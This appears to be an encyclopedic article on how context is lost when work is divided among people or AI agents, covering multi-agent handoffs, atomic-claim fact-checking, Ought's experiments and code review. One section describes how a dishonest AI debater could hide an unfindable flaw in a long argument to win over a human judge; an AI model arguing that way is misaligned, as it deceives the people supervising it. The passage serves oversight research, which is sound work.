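# Loss of context when work is divided into very small tasks, in people and AI systems

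## What is lost when work is divided into small tasks

Decomposition is the division of a job into sub-tasks that separate workers carry out and that someone then combines. It is one of the oldest ways of organising labour, and it is now also used with AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves. A company that wants a long report checked or a computer program written can divide the work among a group of agents. But a person or agent who does one very small piece may not see enough of the whole to tell whether the piece is right, or how much it matters to the result.

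A *worker* is whoever does one sub-task, whether a person or an AI agent. The *grain* of a decomposition is the size of its sub-tasks. Two translators who each take half a book work at a coarse grain. At the fine extreme, one experiment used a separate language model call for each of about a million steps in a puzzle. *Context* is the information a worker has about the job beyond its own sub-task, including the job's purpose, the other sub-tasks and earlier decisions. A *context window* is the amount of text a language model can process at one time. A model with a very large context window can still have almost no context if nobody tells it what the job is for.

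The *orchestrator* is the person or agent that divides the job, briefs the workers and combines their results. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a typical case. A lead agent plans the research, starts several sub-agents that search at the same time, each in its own context window, and writes the answer from what they send back. Each return of results is a *handoff*, the point where one worker's results pass to another, usually as a summary or note. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) stresses that an AI agent handing over work condenses its experience into a short text, and its successor has to continue from that text alone.

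### Where the problem arose

In the pin factory that Adam Smith described in 1776, a man might spend his day on one or two of about eighteen operations. Online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk later divided clerical work in the same way. Workers labeled photographs or transcribed sentences for pay, often without knowing how the customer would use the results.

The research organisation Ought then applied the principle to reasoning, using the term *factored cognition* for breaking sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each by their own clocks. Every copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on. Ought asks which questions such a tree of people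 could answer, and which would stay out of reach however large it grew.

Ought's researchers wanted to train machine-learning systems to deliberate, and the only concrete way they knew was to record people deliberating in small, explicit steps. Ought's 2022 primer, also called *Factored Cognition*, adds that explicit steps let people supervise a language model's reasoning as well as its final answer. The worker's ignorance of the whole, a by-product for the factory owner, was the condition Ought studied. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) asks when a group of people can manage a complex intellectual task although each of them has only minimal context.

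Engineers who work with AI agents now face that research question every day. According to *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), the popular coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex can both start sub-agents, mostly to run work in parallel.

### Why people divide work anyway

The obvious reason to divide work is speed. When Anthropic let its lead agent start three to five sub-agents at once, each able to use several tools at once, research time on complex queries fell by up to 90%. Dividing the work also made some tasks possible. When asked for every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, a single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed, while a group of agents divided up the companies and found the answers. These are the company's own measurements. But its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as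 an ordinary chat.

Small tasks are also simpler, so they can be done by lower-paid workers who need little training. *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) compared whole tasks with equivalent sets of microtasks. The 110 participants added up receipts, sorted lines of text or transcribed half a minute of speech. In the whole version of the arithmetic task, participants saw ten prices and entered a total. In the divided version, they saw one price at a time and added it to a running total, which took about 42 seconds longer. But participants made fewer mistakes with microtasks in all three kinds of work, and 77% preferred them when asked about difficulty.

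This is good evidence for dividing work into small tasks, but a limited test of whether context is lost. Cheng and colleagues chose tasks that split cleanly and have a definite right answer, and each participant did all the pieces of a task herself, so no context had to pass from one person to another. Even so, the researchers cut the speech at natural pauses, into stretches of about six seconds, and suggested that this length may have kept the pieces short while leaving enough context to understand them.

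Dividing work also makes errors easier to locate. A reviewer who rejects a single sentence already knows where the fault is, without having to search a forty-page report for it. According to Ought (2020), a central aim of factored cognition is to make work easier to check and automate by dividing it into smaller steps.

The last reason applies to language models in particular, which reason less well as the text in front of them gets longer. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* attributes the problem to the length of the longest text in any single context window, not to the total. Ten sub-agents that read ten pages each may therefore do better than one agent that reads a hundred, even though the ten read more in total because the orchestrator has to repeat the background in every brief.

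The orchestrator has to repeat the background because sub-agents do not see its context window. Leaving information out keeps a sub-agent's window short, but also causes the loss of context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between two losses of reliability. The attention tax is the reliability a model loses on each step because its window already holds a lot of text, and the handoff tax is the reliability lost because a worker starts from a note instead of the full record. Microsoft similarly warns in *Optimize decomposition granularity*, a training unit for developers, that dividing work too coarsely can overwhelm a single agent, while dividing it too finely brings delay, coordination work and "context fragmentation".

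### Two causes of narrow judgement

A worker may judge one piece of a larger job badly because nobody provided the surrounding information (*missing context*), or because the worker had that information but attended only to the assigned question (*narrow attention*). In both cases the worker returns a neat answer that omits something important, so the two look alike from the outside. They need different remedies, but people who design these systems often lengthen the brief without asking which problem they have.

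Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) observed a failure caused by missing context in *AppSci-Bench*, where they asked language models to build AI agents for business tasks. An orchestrator interviewed a simulated customer, and a coding sub-agent wrote the program using only what the orchestrator sent it. In one build of a contract-review tool, the orchestrator, Claude Opus 4.8, had the name of the field where documents would arrive, "file_data", but told the sub-agent only that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent guessed three other field names, so its program ran but never read the contract it was supposed to review.

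Across 292 builds, the orchestrator had this detail but failed to pass it on in 29, or 9.9%. All 29 were among the 126 builds that involved attachments, so the rate was 23% where the loss could occur. The true rate of lost context is probably higher, because Srivastava and colleagues counted only field names, which either appear in the program or don't. A forgotten business rule can't be detected that way. The strongest orchestrators, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost the name in 18 attachment builds each, while the weakest model lost it in eight. When three of the models worked in their makers' own coding tools, where the same agent read the specification and wrote the code, none of them failed to read an attachment. This suggests that the fault came from the handoff rather than the worker's skill.

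Liu's experiment more clearly separates the effect of changing workers from the effect of losing context. He placed agents in 56 small artificial worlds with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or a chain of eight agents played one round each, with each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. By the end, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds. When each new agent received the complete record instead of a note, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself cause the loss. The length limit caused some of it, but most came from writing each note from the previous one. In the worlds where the loss was largest, letting agents consult the full record as they wrote their notes recovered 70% to 82% of it, even with the same 300-character limit. Liu also found that carelessness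 was not the main problem. Some rules take several rounds to see, and an agent cannot write down a rule it has not yet seen, so some context is lost before anyone can pass it on.

A narrow task can lead a model to leave out important information even when no work is handed off. Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology scenarios for *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. Each described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (air trapped in the chest that compresses the lungs and heart). When asked for all clinically significant findings, four language models reported the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The models still completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases.

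Stronger models differed widely in a smaller test of 24 scenarios. Despite the narrow request, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the dangerous finding in 83% to 96% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in at most 9%, and GPT-5 never, although GPT-5's result for the ordinary nodule request is based on only nine usable pairs of answers. Shin worked alone, built the scenarios from templates and used language models as judges, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between the two instructions.

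Shin answers the objection that the models merely did as they were told by pointing out that people in the classic experiments did too. Of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules, 83% failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted, and 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had a melanoma. This reply seems right, though it does not show that the same process occurs in a model as in a radiologist. For someone who has to divide a job, this hardly matters, because a finding left out under instructions is still lost, and the instructions came from the orchestrator.

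### Two errors that follow

Either cause can lead a worker to misjudge whether something is correct. In Ought's 2020 experiment, for example, participants judged single steps of an argument about a film review without seeing the review. One claim was that the film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, which were genuine, called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The claim looks likely on that evidence, but the full review shows that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate.

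A worker can also be right about a fact but misjudge how much it matters. For example, a nodule work-up can be careful and accurate yet pass over a pneumothorax, which is more urgent. Workers can make the opposite mistake and put too much effort into a minor task. Anthropic's early agents sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query. The company found that agents struggle to judge how much effort a task deserves, so it wrote explicit rules into their instructions, ranging from one agent for a simple fact to more than ten for complex research.

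### Forty claims and a conclusion

An invented example shows how these errors combine. A town council receives a report that makes 40 factual claims and concludes that the town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones, because each electric bus will earn back its extra price in eight years and last twelve. The council's orchestrator assigns one checker to each claim. Each checker gets only a single sentence and the source the report cites for it, and decides whether the source supports the sentence.

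Claim 12 is that an electric bus saves £15,000 a year in running costs. The source gives that figure for a city whose buses cover 80,000 kilometres a year. Claim 19, that an electric bus costs £120,000 more to buy, and claim 31, that the town's own buses cover 40,000 kilometres a year, are also accurate. Even if all 40 checkers correctly approve their claims, the conclusion is still wrong. If savings depend on distance, the town will save about £7,500 a year on each bus and take sixteen years to recover the extra £120,000, four years longer than the bus lasts. To find the error, a checker would have to compare the source for claim 12 with claim 31, and no checker had both. No checker was given the conclusion either, because it was not one of the 40 claims.

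The checker that ticked claim 12 misjudged its correctness, because the claim is true of the city in the source but false of the town that is about to spend the money. If checkers are allowed to add remarks, they can also misjudge importance. Suppose the checker of claim 3 finds that the town's bus service began in 1928, not 1926 as stated in the report, and marks an error. The checker of claim 12 notices the 80,000 kilometres but mentions it as a small point of wording. An orchestrator that counts verdicts then has 39 sound claims and one wrong date. It corrects only the date, and the council buys the buses on the basis of a claim that is false for its town.

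The fix depends on the cause. If the checker had only the sentence and its source, context was missing, and adding the town's mileage to the brief might have been enough. But if the checker had the whole report, including the mileage, and still answered only whether the source gives £15,000, more pages would not help, and the orchestrator would have to ask a different question.

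## Judging whether a piece is correct without seeing the whole

Like the council's orchestrator in the bus example, many automated fact-checking systems split a long text into statements small enough to check one at a time, then count the verdicts. Fact-checking is well suited to studying the loss of context because researchers can compare the verdicts on the pieces with a verdict on the whole text.

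### Checking a text claim by claim

Most of these systems follow the procedure in *FActScore* (2023), by Min, Krishna and colleagues, though the language models it used are long out of date. A model first breaks each sentence into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that can be judged true or false on their own. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) splits one sentence about the actor Liam Neeson into six such claims, including that he gained recognition in the mid-1990s and that *Schindler's List* is a film.

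The system then finds passages about the person in a trusted source such as Wikipedia. For each claim, it sends a model a separate request containing the person's name, the passages and the claim, and asks whether the claim is true or false. The FActScore of the text is the percentage of claims that the model judges true. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic claims, and Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, calculate that comparing each claim with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

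Sometimes the reader needs a yes or no rather than a percentage. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) accepts a sentence only if every claim in it passes, the same rule Tang and colleagues used. This rule is much stricter than a percentage, and each extra claim makes it stricter.

### Claims that lose their subject or their conditions

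An atomic claim may no longer identify its subject. One claim in Wanner and colleagues' data was that "the sitcom" had Matthew Perry as a lead actor. The checking model accepted it, perhaps because Perry starred in a famous sitcom. The model rejected the claim once it named *The Matt Payne Show*, in which Perry did not play the lead.

Naming the person in a claim doesn't always make clear who it is about. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, and a claim that she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. A checker who sees only that claim can confirm it from a page about a different Ann Jansson. They tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. When each atomic claim was checked without added context, the checking model reached the right verdict using evidence about the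 right person 68.7% of the time. It rejected only 22.4% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported.

The usual fix is *decontextualisation*, which means rewriting a claim to include enough context to be understood alone. For example, "She" becomes "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer". Three ways of doing this raised accuracy to between 73.4% and 76.2%, but even the one that caught the most unsupported claims rejected only 38.8% of them.

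Rewriting can also make a claim fail the check, because the source has to support each added detail. Suppose the claim is that an album came out in 2018, and the rewriter changes "the album" to "the *Blackpink in Your Area* compilation album". If a source confirms the date but never calls the album a compilation, the checker rejects the claim, and the reader looks for a mistake in the date. Gunjal and Durrett found such needless additions in 1.7% of claims with a cautious rewriting prompt and in 9.6% with a looser one. These shares are small, but a single biography can contain dozens of claims.

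The rewriter can also add something false. In one of Wanner and colleagues' examples, the true claim that a Mexican wrestler began his career failed the check because the rewriter had given him another wrestler's legal name. Showing the checker both the short claim and the longer version, with an instruction to judge only the short one, fixed the problem in that case. But they also found that the overall score depends heavily on how the text is split, rewritten and checked. Across nine combinations of these methods on the same set of biographies, the average score ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%, though the results don't show which score is right. A statement such as "46% of the claims are accurate" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the checkers got their context.

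Decontextualisation doesn't always help. When Tang and colleagues tried it on seven datasets, it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in each, but GPT-4's average accuracy stayed the same and several smaller models became slightly less accurate. They suggest that the models could often guess the missing context, especially when they already had the right document. Decontextualisation therefore seems most useful when a claim could refer to several people or things, or when the model still has to search for evidence.

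Decontextualisation is less useful for claim 12 in the bus report, the £15,000 saving. That claim has no pronoun or ambiguous name to replace, but it omits the yearly mileage behind the figure. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, that decontextualisation resolves references but does not settle which population, period or measure a claim applies to. A careful rewriter with the source could add the mileage. But the source probably also gives the city's climate, its fuel prices and the age of its fleet, and the rewriter can't tell which to include without knowing that the report is about a town whose buses drive half as far. More generally, a worker who can't see the purpose of a job can't judge whether the work is harmful.

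### True statements in a misleading order

A text can mislead through the way it connects its claims, even if every claim includes its full subject and conditions. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test of this called MontageLie. They took 1,303 television transcripts and works of literature, each with a correct summary. A language model listed the events in each summary, shuffled them, and wrote a new summary in which they appeared to happen in the shuffled order.

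In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The false version describes the same events but puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. Human annotators examined a sample of 200 false summaries and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

Zheng and colleagues then measured how well different methods could tell true summaries from false ones. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the chance that a method gives a true summary a higher score than a false one, so 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore, running on GPT-4o mini, scored 50.45. GPT-4o mini scored 64.23 when it read the whole summary beside the source. Methods that split the text into sentences scored between 51.62 and 56.63, but they used other models, so the comparison between sentences and atomic claims is only rough.

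These models are old (GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024), and a current model would probably score higher than 64 when it reads the whole text, so that figure needs a newer test before anyone relies on it. The claim-by-claim result should stay valid longer because a better model can't improve it. Every claim in the false summary is true, so even a perfect checker would give both summaries full marks and score exactly 50.

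Zheng and colleagues repaired the method by adding a separate check on order. Their system, DoveScore, sorts the claims into events and descriptions and checks each claim as before. It then compares the order of the correct events in the summary with their order in the source. The score is

α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

where α is the share of claims that are events, E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, and O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Take a summary with four events and one description, all true. Four events make six pairs. If three of those pairs are in the wrong order, the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6, while FActScore would give the same summary 100%.

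With this addition, GPT-4o mini scored 65.25, slightly higher than when it read the whole text. So checking the pieces can work about as well as reading the whole if someone also checks the relation that matters, but the designer has to know in advance which relation that is. A check on the order of events would not find the mileage mismatch in the bus report. Programmers can run a finished program to see whether its parts fit together, but somebody has to read a report to find out.

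### How small errors add up

Checkers also make mistakes when they have all the context they need, and the effect of those mistakes depends on the number of pieces. Suppose all 40 claims in the bus report are true, and each checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently of the others. If the council requires every claim to pass, the report has about a 55% chance of failing (1 − 0.98^40). With 100 true claims, the chance would be about 87%. For 40 claims, it would fall to 5% only if each checker wrongly rejected no more than about one true claim in 780.

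The council then learns very little from a failed report. Suppose that one of the 40 claims is false and that its checker has a 90% chance of catching it. That report fails about 95% of the time, compared with 55% for a perfect one. The council would do better to look at which claims failed. On average the checkers wrongly reject fewer than one claim per report (40 × 0.02 = 0.8), so a person can review the rejections quickly. If a second, independent checker reviews each rejected claim and the council counts only claims that both checkers reject, a wholly true report fails just 1.6% of the time. However, the two checkers together catch a false claim 81% of the time instead of 90%.

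The 55% figure assumes that the checkers' errors are independent. This assumption is weak because forty copies of one language model are likely to misread the same kinds of sentence. Their wrong rejections would then be concentrated in a few reports, and fewer than 55% of true reports would fail. But a second opinion from the same model would help much less, because it would often repeat the mistake.

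Magomere and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when they checked long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, each of which their system split into more than 30 claims. They measured success by macro-F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported answers and has a maximum of 100. One checking model scored 59.2 and another only 18.7. They attribute the second model's result to the length of the answers combined with its habit of confidently rejecting claims. They combined the verdicts with a harmonic mean, which one very low value can pull down, so confidently rejecting a single supported claim could give a long answer a low score.

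### People who judged one step of an argument

The checkers in these studies are language models. In its 2020 experiment with film reviews, Ought put people in the same position.

An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with several subclaims, and supported each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that might undermine the case. Each participant saw one step of the case, either the main claim with its subclaims, which they had to assume were true, or one subclaim with its quotations. They then estimated how likely that claim or subclaim was to be true.

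Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments in total, including those on simpler versions of the arguments. When participants saw a claim with no evidence, they guessed correctly for only 20 of 51 claims, so they could not reliably tell from the claims alone which were true.

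With the most favourable settings, the step-by-step judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. That looks good by Ought's main standard, which was to avoid accepting false claims. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. The settings determined how to combine different people's estimates and how high the combined estimate had to be for a claim to be accepted. With another plausible choice, the judges accepted half of the true claims and eight or nine of the false ones (Ought's own counts differ). People disagreed so much about individual steps that the outcome depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers.

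The judges were best at noticing a step that looked implausible. Nine of the arguments for false claims contained a step they rated very weak, compared with one of the arguments for true claims. They were much worse at noticing missing evidence, which Ought found they had overlooked in eight of the nine false claims they accepted. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Each subclaim is consistent with the claim, but none shows that the reviewer was pleased because of the political statement, and the reviewer in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history. An AI code reviewer may similarly fail to notice that a programmer forgot to write a safeguard.

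The second expert often could not help, because rebuttals had to be quotations of up to 200 characters, and a quotation cannot show that the review never says something. Sometimes a short quotation made a false claim look more than 60% likely, although anyone who read the whole review would have put it below 10%. The context needed to correct that impression was spread over perhaps 5,000 characters, and no single quotation contained it.

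Some true claims were rejected for a similar reason. One review describes the small humiliations that the main character, Ruth, endures before she snaps. No single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Indirect evidence of this kind contributed to six of the twelve wrong rejections. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight, so dividing the task was not the only cause.

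The experiment was small and exploratory, and Ought's own employees, who knew its goals, wrote the arguments. The results are reasonable evidence that people can reject some bad arguments from fragments, but they do not show that people can do so reliably, or that dividing an argument into more steps worked better than a single step with quotations.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In Ought's experiment, the second expert had read the review and could often see what was wrong. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a harder case. It concerns debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two of them argue for opposite answers and a human judge follows the dispute down to one small step. Debate works if the honest side can point to the step that is wrong. But a dishonest debater can produce a long argument that contains a flaw without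 either side knowing where it is. The honest debater can then only insist that there is a mistake, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, and divides the claim into 100 statements: there is no factor in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. At least one statement is false, but to identify it the honest debater would have to find a factor, and for well-chosen numbers of this size nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. If only one range contains a factor, and each range is equally likely to be that one, a judge who sees a single statement is right to call it 99% likely, even though the whole argument is certainly wrong.

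Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then argues that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example of the prime number, the estimator can give each range a 99% chance of containing no factor. Together, those small doubts are enough to undermine the conclusion, and since the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't show that any one estimate is wrong.

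Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win under these rules with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. A list of 100 empty ranges is not stable, since a 1% doubt about each is enough to overturn it. Someone defending a true claim therefore has to find a more stable argument, and there may not be one. This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and it is still unknown how many practical questions have stable arguments.

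### When finer checking helps

There is still a good case for checking small pieces. Tang and colleagues give the example of an interview about delayed flights. One guest mentions that airlines blame both the weather and labour problems, and another accepts the weather as an excuse but not the labour problems. A model writes in its summary that some airlines consider both factors beyond their control "but experts disagree". A hurried reader might well miss the error. When the sentence is split into four claims, one of them is that experts disagree about the weather, which is plainly wrong.

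The same thing happens on a larger scale with long answers. Magomere and colleagues tested DyDecomp, a system that hardly split its texts at all. It caught only 8% of the Copilot answers that were not fully supported, while their own method, which split texts more finely, caught 50%. Unsupported answers usually mix true and false statements, and a search based on a long, mixed passage is less likely to find the page that contradicts one detail. But the finer method also accepted only 61% of the supported answers, against 94% for DyDecomp. It was stricter with true and false answers alike, as one would expect when each answer has more parts that can fail the check.

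The finest split was not the best one either. Magomere and colleagues compared several methods across six sets of texts:

| Method | Average number of claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 65.91 |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.14 | 71.75 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.33 | 69.76 |
| FActScore prompt | 22.92 | 65.51 |

In the last three rows, the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, split the texts. Replacing the FActScore prompt with the VeriScore prompt, which limits the output to verifiable claims, raised the score by about four points and cut the number of claims by nearly two thirds. The prompts differ in more than the size of the pieces they produce, so not all of the gain comes from larger pieces. But some of the smallest pieces were useless, such as the claim that 12 February 2025 is a date.

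Other comparisons between split and unsplit claims give mixed results. When Tang and colleagues split individual sentences into two to four claims each, GPT-4's accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points while its cost doubled. The accuracy of other checkers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. In *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2025), Hu, Long and Wang concluded that splitting brings both accuracy gains and noise, and that the balance between them varies.

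Dey and Collomosse (2026) suggest in *The Warrant Gap* that accuracy depends heavily on how a claim is split. They had models break every claim into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. On a set of short claims, this reduced the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 88.7% to 61.1%. When they let the number of pieces vary with the content of the claim, the same model scored 93.3%. Across two models and four datasets, this flexible splitting beat checking the whole claim directly in four of eight cases. Both models are small, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would perform.

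Fixed slots can also make a claim seem supported because there is evidence for each part, even when no evidence connects the parts. One document may confirm that a minister visited a city, and another that there was a protest in the city in May, although neither shows that the minister was there in May. Dey and Collomosse address this by checking the evidence found for the separate slots again, this time against the full claim. In the ten cases where slots had reduced accuracy, this extra check recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy.

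They also measured whether the evidence a model cited supported its verdict. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.4% accuracy when it checked claims directly, but by a separate model's estimate, its cited evidence justified only 29.7% of the claims it marked as supported. With slots and the extra check, its accuracy fell to 53.8%, while the share of justified verdicts rose to 68.1%. An orchestrator who will act on the verdicts without reading further should prefer direct checking here, but one who has time to read the cited evidence may reasonably prefer the finer method, because its evidence more often justifies the verdict.

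## Judging how much a piece matters without seeing the whole

A checker with one sentence and its source can often tell whether the sentence is true. The importance of a problem is harder to judge, because it depends on what other problems there are and what the finished work is for. Someone who reviews only chapter 7, however carefully, can find its worst problem but can't tell whether that problem is worse than the ones in chapter 4.

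A worker who sees only one piece tends to judge how bad a problem is compared with the rest of that piece, which is easier than judging how much it matters to the whole. That judgment may be correct and still mislead an orchestrator who has to compare ten pieces.

### Ten reviewers and one bad chapter

In an invented example, an orchestrator gives each of ten reviewers one chapter of a long report and asks for the chapter's three worst problems. The report has eight serious problems, all in chapter 4. The other chapters have only small faults, such as a clumsy caption or an inconsistent heading.

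Every reviewer follows the instructions, and the orchestrator receives 30 reports, three of serious problems and 27 of trivial ones. The chapter 4 reviewer leaves out the other five serious problems, and the orchestrator can't tell from the reports that they exist, because every reviewer has sent exactly three. If each reviewer also marks one problem as the worst, nine of the ten marks go to trivial problems.

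The limit of three does this damage because the problems are bunched together. If the eight problems had been distributed randomly among the ten chapters, the chance of any chapter having more than three would be only about 5%. But problems often bunch in real work, where one chapter may have a rushed author or bad data.

The orchestrator could add a second pass, in which one person compares all 30 reports and ranks them. This puts the three serious problems at the top, so the reader can skip many of the reports about captions. Ranking alone can't recover the other five serious problems, because nobody wrote them down. But all three problems from chapter 4 outrank everything from the other chapters, so its reviewer probably had more to report. The orchestrator can ask that reviewer for three more problems at a time until a trivial one appears. The first request brings three more serious problems,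 and the second brings the last two and a trivial one, for a total of 36 reports. Asking every reviewer for eight problems at the start would also work, but it would produce 80 reports, and someone would have to guess the number eight.

A shared absolute scale takes even less work. The orchestrator defines a serious problem in advance, perhaps as one that would change the report's recommendation, and asks workers for every problem that meets the definition and no others. The worker on chapter 4 now reports eight problems, and the workers on the other chapters report none.

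This depends on ten people applying the definition the same way while each sees only one chapter. If the other nine reviewers each call one small fault serious, the orchestrator gets 17 reports, eight of which matter, which is still much better than three in 30. The opposite error does more harm. The reviewer of chapter 4, who sees many bad problems, may grade them against each other and call only the worst three serious, and then five are lost again. Reviewers also have to know the recommendation. Neither method finds a problem that becomes serious only when someone puts two chapters together, like the mileage mismatch in the bus report.

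### People overweight what is in front of them

Psychologists call it *narrow framing* when people decide each part of a problem separately and ignore how the parts combine. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 people to imagine facing two decisions at the same time. In one, they could take a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, they could take a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain (84%) and gambled on the loss (87%). Altogether 73% chose that pair, and only 3% chose the opposite one. The pairs add up as follows:

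| Pair of choices | 25% chance of | 75% chance of |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, gamble on the loss | gaining $240 | losing $760 |
| Gamble on the gain, sure loss | gaining $250 | losing $750 |

The unpopular pair is $10 better in both columns. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one.

The first group had all the information and was told to look at both decisions before choosing, so the cause was narrow attention rather than missing context. If an orchestrator lets each worker pick the best option for one piece and nobody adds up the choices, the combination may be poor even if every worker can see all the other pieces.

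People also give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has listed. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed participants a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. The full diagram had six named groups of causes and a branch for all other problems, which received 7.8%. Other participants saw a diagram with three of the groups removed, including faults in the ignition and the starting system. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose to only 14.0%. Participants shifted most of the difference to the causes still listed, raising the battery's share from 26% to 43%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the unlisted causes, giving them about 22% when they fell under "all other problems" and 44% when the diagram listed them.

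The worker's own piece is the battery in this experiment. It looks more important than it is because the worker doesn't leave enough room for what is out of sight. (Managers who divide a project make a related mistake when they neglect the work of coordination.)

Tversky and Koehler (1994) offered a general account in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description gets a certain amount of support, s, from whatever evidence comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

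s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of a category usually brings more evidence to mind, so people give the parts more total support than they give the category as a whole. Students' average estimate of the share of deaths in the United States due to natural causes was 58%, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

This matters to anyone who divides a job unevenly. Suppose a council asks whether technical or legal trouble is more likely to delay its electric buses. If each has a support of 3, each gets 50%. If the orchestrator then splits technical trouble into charging, batteries and software, with supports of 2, 1.5 and 1, the technical share rises to 4.5 / 7.5, or 60%, though nothing about the buses has changed. These experiments tested people's probability estimates, so applying the results to ratings of importance, or to language models,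 is an extrapolation. I would still distrust any ranking in which one area looks large and also has the most sub-tasks.

### What more context does for an AI code reviewer

Programmers often ask a language model to review a *diff*, the lines that a change adds to or removes from a program. The model may or may not see the rest of the program, so researchers can vary this context and measure its effect.

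Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, tested AI code review on 1,438 changes to Go programs. For each change, they had a human reviewer's comment and the revision that followed. One model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote review comments, and a second model turned each comment into revised code. A review succeeded if at least one comment led to exactly the revision people had made. Even the human reviewers' own comments passed this harsh test only 36.09% of the time.

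Given only the diff, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 17.15% of cases when asked for the single most important issue and 21.83% when asked for all issues. The success rate rose to 25.59% when Sun and colleagues still asked for all issues but added the function around the change and similar code from other files in the same change.

Because the model and the prompt stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence here that missing context makes reviews worse. Part of the 3.76-point gain may come from longer lists, though. They grew from 3.1 comments to 4.1 on average, and every extra comment is another chance to succeed. A similar amount of randomly chosen code from the same change brought a gain of 1.21 points, about a third as much.

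The same context helped DeepSeek-V3 much less when the model had to name only the most important issue, adding just 1.16 points. The context seems to have helped the model notice more issues without helping it much to pick the one the human reviewer picked. In one case the reviewer objected only to an underscore at the start of a constant's name, but the model listed the underscore second, after a missing explanatory comment.

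Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should use the model's list but not trust its order. Their figures make the order look more reliable than that. In their longest lists, which averaged 7.2 comments, the first comment accounted for about 273 of the 403 successes. They also measure success by agreement with one human reviewer, and it isn't obvious that an underscore matters more than a missing explanation.

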